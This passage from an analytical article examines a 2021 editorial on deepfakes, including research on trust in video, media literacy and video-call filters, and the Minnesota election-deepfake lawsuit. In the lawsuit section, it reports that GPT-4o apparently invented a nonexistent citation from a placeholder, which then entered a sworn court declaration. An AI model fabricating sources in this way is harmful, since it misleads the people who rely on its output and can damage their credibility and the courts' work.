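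Outside the laboratory, doubts about a video can matter even when the person in it isn't accused of anything. Schiff and colleagues mention a video that showed Gabon's president in good health. An allegation that it was a deepfake helped prompt a failed military coup.

### Trust in the source

The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris thinks predictions of disaster are overblown, because the strength of video evidence depends on its source as well as its content. Mind Matters' *Philosopher* quotes an essay in which Harris argues that footage from a reputable news organization is powerful evidence, while realistic footage from an anonymous account is not. People also judge testimony by who gives it.

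The bribery example shows how much a source can help. The second row has 20 genuine clips and 20 fakes. If a broadcaster's checks let through all the genuine clips but only two of the fakes, a politician in a broadcast clip has a 91% chance of being guilty, compared with 50% for one in a clip picked at random from the whole collection.

Harris's view has some historical support. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that manipulated photographs are important precedents for deepfakes, and that social norms about recordings make deepfakes much less worrying. Video was also less safe before deepfakes than the phrase "last frontier" implies. In April 2018, a clip that appeared to show a child's kidnapping spread on WhatsApp in India and set off mob violence that killed at least nine people. The clip came from a Pakistani child safety film that ends with an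 actor holding up a sign telling viewers to look after their children. Someone had cut that ending with ordinary editing, which misled people who didn't know where the clip came from.

Relying on sources has drawbacks too. Some of the most important footage comes from bystanders and protesters with no established reputation, and their genuine videos would lose the most value. News organizations could check this footage and vouch for it, but Chesney and Citron warn that the fear of being fooled may make them slower to report real events. Many people also don't trust news organizations. In four of the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no false claim said they trusted the media.

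Harris still sees some threat. In *Real Fakes* (2022), he argues that people can lose knowledge wherever fakes are likely to exist, even if none do. He adds that people who could tell real from fake may decide that checking takes too much work, and so never form a true belief.

Recent experiments on a supposed witness's video partly test Harris's view. The second experiment in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) varied whether participants received a deepfake warning and whether the witness seemed credible. Participants rated the information in the video as more reliable when the witness was credible, as Harris would expect, but the witness's credibility didn't affect how likely they thought the video was to be a deepfake. The warning made them more suspicious of the video and lowered its perceived reliability, especially when the witness was credible,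 so it removed part of the advantage of a credible source.

The video in that experiment was a deepfake, so the warning was accurate. A false warning about a genuine video might have a similar effect if people cannot tell the difference. In the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, the politicians in effect gave a false warning, which mostly failed against video. One plausible explanation is that people discount a warning from someone with an obvious motive to lie, in which case the source matters for warnings as well as for videos.

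### Warnings and media literacy

Hancock and Bailenson expect people to adapt to deepfakes as they did to email spam. This is a reasonable reply to the fear of mass deception but a poor reply to Fallis, because viewers who avoid being deceived by distrusting every video also learn nothing from genuine ones.

Chesney and Citron write that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. If they are right, the education that Hancock and Bailenson recommend also helps guilty people deny genuine evidence, a difficulty the editorial doesn't address. The effect depends on what people are taught. Telling them that any video could be fake gives liars an excuse, but teaching them to trace a clip's source could make that excuse easier to refute.

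The editorial's main evidence for adaptation is the Korean experiment by Hwang, Ryu and Jeong (2021) in the same special issue. Hancock and Bailenson write that the experiment's media literacy program "builds resilience to believing deepfakes". But lower belief in deepfakes could mean either that people have learned to recognize them or that they have become suspicious of all video. To tell which, researchers also need to measure belief in genuine video.

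In the 2023 film study by Murphy and colleagues, genuine clips made real films more believable even after viewers were warned about invented ones. This is encouraging, but the viewers had little reason to resist the footage, since hardly anyone has a political stake in whether a film remake exists.

Studies in which people try to spot fakes suggest that suspicion also makes them reject genuine videos. Participants in *Is this real?*, *Synthetic Realities* and the test by Shykula and colleagues rejected between 24% and 36% of the genuine videos. But people who are looking for fakes probably reject more genuine video than people scrolling through a news feed.

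*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) reports that deepfakes can still influence people who have been warned about them. This fits Petrova's finding that fact-checks don't fully repair a politician's reputation. A warning can therefore make people doubt a video without undoing its effect on them.

Some evidence of misplaced doubt comes from outside experiments. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (2023), which Gillian Murphy co-wrote, analyzes tweets about deepfakes posted during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The researchers warn that careless labeling of suspected deepfakes may cast suspicion on real media. However, people who tweet about deepfakes already have the subject in mind, so their tweets can't show how common such doubts are among other people who watched footage of the war.

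## How researchers and a federal court have used the editorial

The editorial is partly an appeal to social scientists to study how deepfakes affect people. Hancock and Bailenson ask whether exposure to deepfakes undermines trust in the media, how people might use deepfakes when dealing with each other, and how to counter them. Most of the experiments described so far deal with trust or countermeasures. The question about everyday use leads to live video, which Hancock and Bailenson discuss on the last page.

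### Deepfakes in live conversation

In 2021, people who talked about deepfakes meant recorded video. Hancock and Bailenson call real-time deepfakes, filters that alter a person's face during a video call, another frontier. One filter makes speakers appear to look at the camera when they are looking elsewhere on the screen. Developers were working on others to make speakers seem warmer or more likable.

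The editorial classes these filters as AI-mediated communication, in which an AI system modifies, augments or generates messages between people for one of them. Unlike in the fake Obama video, the person on screen has chosen the alteration, but the person at the other end of the call may not know about it.

The editorial's main example is a 2016 experiment by Oh, Bailenson and colleagues, in which software exaggerated people's smiles while they talked in pairs. According to Hancock and Bailenson, people who saw their partner's enhanced smile felt more positive afterwards and used more positive words, although they almost never noticed the filter. The effect didn't depend on anyone believing a false statement, so research on lies would not capture it.

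Hancock and Bailenson don't mention that the experiment in *Let the avatar brighten your smile* used avatars. The partners saw each other as animated characters in a virtual environment, not in retouched video. An exaggerated smile may be harder to notice on a cartoon face than on a real one. Earlier in the editorial, Hancock and Bailenson warn that studies with "relatively cartoonish animations" may not predict how people respond to realistic video, and that warning also applies to this experiment.

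Their other example is an MIT Media Lab project, described in a 2021 master's thesis, that showed speakers a live version of themselves performing confidently. It reportedly improved their mood and creativity. Because the speakers are watching themselves, the filter doesn't have to deceive anyone.

### Filters, avatars and lies

In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) tested how common video call features affect trust and lie detection. They took 160 webcam recordings of people telling true or false stories about someone they knew, and ran them through Microsoft Teams. One version left the speaker unaltered. A second smoothed the skin, adjusted the lighting and replaced the background, and a third replaced the speaker with an avatar designed to look like them.

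The 2,000 participants, who lived in the United States, each watched six clips of about 40 seconds. The speaker lied in half of them. About half the participants saw only one version, while the rest saw two clips of each version. After every clip, participants judged whether the speaker was lying and rated how trustworthy the speaker seemed. The table gives trust on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means "moderately trustworthy".

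| Version | Group | Trust | Judged truthful | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One version only | 0.51 | 59.9% | 52.3% |
| Retouched | One version only | 0.50 | 58.1% | 51.1% |
| Avatar | One version only | 0.49 | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Original | Mixed | 0.50 | 59.7% | 54.1% |
| Retouched | Mixed | 0.48 | 57.6% | 52.2% |
| Avatar | Mixed | 0.42 | 57.7% | 53.4% |

Avatars lost the most trust when participants also saw real faces. The drop of 0.08 is real but modest, about a third of one step on the five-point scale participants used. Participants in the mixed group were also less confident in their judgments of retouched speakers and avatars. But they were no more likely to call these speakers liars, and their accuracy didn't change significantly.

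The result for accuracy is weaker than it looks. Navajas Fernández and colleagues say they could detect changes of three to five percentage points, but participants who saw the original clips were only two to four points better than chance, so the filters could have removed most of that advantage without producing a significant result.

The cues participants said they used did change. With the original clips, 42% said they had relied on gaze and eye contact and 33% on how fluently the person spoke. With avatars, the figures were 17% and 52%. Removing the speaker's real face made little measurable difference to accuracy, which fits the editorial's view that liars give no reliable signal. No one in the experiment had to tell real footage from fake, so it didn't test the editorial's guess about deepfake detection.

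In the 2016 experiment, participants easily noticed the avatars and trusted the speakers less. Hardly anyone in the 2026 experiment noticed the enhanced smiles, which made people feel better. Perhaps an alteration reduces trust only when people can see it, but the two experiments differ in many other ways, and the 2026 participants watched recordings of strangers instead of talking to anyone.

### What later papers cite it for

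Navajas Fernández and colleagues use the editorial mostly as background. They cite it for the need to understand how AI video tools affect people's judgments, and as an example of research on deepfakes, which they contrast with everyday filters. They once list it among previous work "studying" deepfakes, though it reports no study, and they don't credit it with any particular result.

In *The public mental representations of deepfake technology*, Caci, Giordano and colleagues (2024) analyzed 166 answers about deepfakes on the question-and-answer site Quora. In their introduction, they cite the editorial and another 2021 article for the claim that malicious deepfakes undermine trust in institutions, media, online platforms and societal values. Hancock and Bailenson write only, in their closing paragraph, that deepfakes have "the potential to undermine our trust in media". Caci and colleagues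 therefore state a possibility as fact and extend it from media to institutions and values. Hancock and Bailenson encouraged this by overstating what Vaccari and Chadwick's Obama experiment had found about trust.

Caci and colleagues also cite the editorial for possible benefits of deepfakes, which is fair, since it discusses several. Their analysis of Quora doesn't depend on either citation. Two papers are too few to show how researchers generally use the editorial, but they show that a reader can take it as a call for research or as evidence. Hancock himself cited it as evidence in a sworn statement to a federal court in 2024.

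### The Minnesota lawsuit

In 2023 Minnesota made it a crime to share certain deepfakes within 90 days before an election. The law applies if the person sharing the deepfake knows or reasonably should know that it is a deepfake, lacks the consent of the person depicted, and intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. The deepfake must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. A 2024 amendment extended the ban to periods before party conventions and during absentee voting, and made candidates who break the law forfeit their nomination or office. *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces the main provisions from a later court opinion.

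In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan, published a video with an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice and labeled it as parody. Elon Musk shared it without saying it was parody, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, reshared Musk's post. In September 2024, Kohls and Franson sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, and a county attorney, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the state from enforcing the law while the case continues. Their account of the dispute appears in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, one of the two organizations representing them.

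American courts often regard counterspeech, the practice of answering false speech with true speech, as a better remedy than punishment. Ellison therefore had reason to show that counterspeech works poorly against deepfakes, which made the editorial's comparison between video and words relevant. On November 1, 2024, he submitted declarations from two experts, Hancock and Jevin West of the University of Washington.

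Ellison argued that many people who see a deepfake will never see the reply. The plaintiffs answered, in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2024), that this is true of all speech. They had a point, because if a deepfake misleads no more people than a written lie does, Ellison's argument would justify punishing written lies too. Hancock distinguished the two in paragraph 19 of his declaration, where he wrote that deepfake videos are "more likely to be believed than text-based misinformation".

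### Two articles that didn't exist

The 12-page declaration had 15 citations, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024). In mid-November the plaintiffs told the court that the article cited in paragraph 21 did not exist. The law professor Eugene Volokh then checked the other sources and could not find the one cited in paragraph 19 either, as he reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law*. That citation had a plausible title, "Deepfakes and the Illusion of Authenticity", and named a real journal. It was convincing enough that Google's AI-generated search summary treated the article as real, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Androids Dreaming of Electric Sheep* (2024).

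On November 27 Hancock acknowledged both errors, as well as a wrong list of authors for a real article. Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes his explanation at length. He had outlined his points in Word, with the placeholder "[cite]" where he meant to add a reference. He believed he had then pasted some of these points into GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to draft a short paragraph. The model apparently treated the placeholder as an instruction and invented a reference. Hancock pasted the result into his document, which then lacked the placeholder that would have reminded him to add the real source.

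Hancock wrote that the real source for paragraph 19 was page 150 of his editorial with Bailenson, which he had already cited in paragraph 17. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Acknowledgment of AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert’s Declaration* (2024) quotes him as standing "firmly behind each of the claims" in the declaration and reports his statement that the most recent research supported all of them. Ellison asked the court to accept a corrected version.

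The plaintiffs objected on December 4 in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison’s Motion* (2024). They argued that if Hancock had edited the text "extensively", as he said, he should have noticed articles he had never heard of. They also suggested that he had been practicing AI-mediated communication, and pointed out that he had suggested people should disclose it.

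### What page 150 supports

In a footnote to the same filing, the plaintiffs disputed that the editorial supports paragraph 19 at all. They quoted its statement on page 149 that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. They also quoted its remark that the impact of deepfakes "has the potential to be greater", which they called speculation.

They left out a sentence later in the same paragraph that helps Hancock. It states, without any "may" or "potential", that misleading visual information is more likely than misleading words to create false perceptions, because people trust what resembles the real world. The relevant wordings are close enough to set side by side:

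| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Editorial, on the impact of deepfakes | "has the potential to be greater than that of verbal deception" |
| Editorial, on misleading visual information | "more likely to generate false perceptions than misleading verbal content" |
| Declaration, paragraph 19 | "more likely to be believed than text-based misinformation" |
| Hancock's explanation of November 27 | "may be more likely to be trusted than verbal messages" |

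Hancock was right that page 150 of the editorial makes roughly the claim he needed, so the plaintiffs were wrong to say that the editorial offers no support, at least if an earlier publication making the same claim counts as support.

Their quotation about detection doesn't refute the claim either. The studies behind it concern lies told by real people, not fabricated footage. And even for lies, equal accuracy doesn't mean that people believe equal numbers of them. If half the messages are true, accuracy is

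$$A = \frac{T + (1 - F)}{2}$$

where *T* is the share of true messages that people believe and *F* is the share of false ones they believe. Suppose people believe 55% of true texts and 45% of false ones, but 70% of true videos and 60% of false ones. Accuracy is 55% in both cases, yet the false videos fool many more people. A medium that makes people more trusting overall could therefore be more dangerous without changing their accuracy.

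These numbers are invented, however, and the editorial has no real ones. Its sentence about false perceptions is based on Sundar's model of credibility, not on an experiment. A court would want to know whether deepfakes actually are more believable, and the plaintiffs were right that page 150 is weak evidence of that.

The reasons also differ. In paragraph 19, Hancock said video is more believable because it appeals to several senses at once, while the editorial attributes this to realism. The editorial's main point about the senses is that sight tends to crowd out hearing, which if anything suggests that hearing adds little.

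The drafting process may explain part of the mismatch. The prompt that Hancock reconstructed from memory includes the points that deepfake videos are "more likely to be believed" and draw on multiple senses, but nothing about text. GPT-4o may have added the comparison with text-based misinformation. However, Hancock said he could not remember his exact prompt, and he may have added the comparison himself while editing.

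His later summary, which uses "may", is the most accurate of the four wordings, but it makes a weaker claim than the declaration he was defending. The editorial was also an odd choice to cite as "the most recent" research in November 2024, because most of the experiments comparing deepfakes with text came out after it. Hwang, Ryu and Jeong's experiment in the same special issue would have been better support because its result matches his claim.

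### The ruling and the appeal

On January 10, 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's declaration in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*. Because she would not consider his testimony at all, she denied as moot the request to file a corrected declaration. She accepted that he had not cited fake sources on purpose and did not fault him for using AI in research. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She found it particularly troubling that he normally checked references with software for academic articles but had not done so for the court.

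The judge wrote that the fake citations would be a problem "even if the propositions are substantively accurate", so she had no need to compare paragraph 19 with page 150, and she did not decide what the editorial shows. It would be a mistake to cite the order as rejecting or supporting the editorial's claims about video.

The argument about counterspeech remained in the case after the exclusion because the US District Court for the District of Minnesota admitted West's declaration, which also discusses the limits of counterspeech against deepfakes. The plaintiffs had called this discussion a legal conclusion that an expert may not offer. The judge disagreed, treating the effectiveness of counterspeech as a question of fact that bears on whether the law is constitutional. Research on deepfakes could therefore still matter later in the case.

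On the same day, the judge refused the injunction for reasons unrelated to either expert. She found that the law didn't cover Kohls's videos because he labeled them as parody, and that Franson had waited too long to sue. The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit affirmed the decision on February 9, 2026. It held that Franson, who had voted for the law in 2023, had not sufficiently explained why she waited 16 months after its passage to sue. The plaintiffs' lawyers had said they wanted guidance on the constitutional claims, but the court declined to give any, as the extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy show. Minnesota can keep enforcing the law while the lawsuit continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

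In March 2026, the plaintiffs asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it refused. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports that the case is now on hold for possible coordination with a similar challenge that X Corp., Musk's social media company, filed in 2025. Ellison has asked a federal judge to dismiss that challenge, arguing that X has not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.
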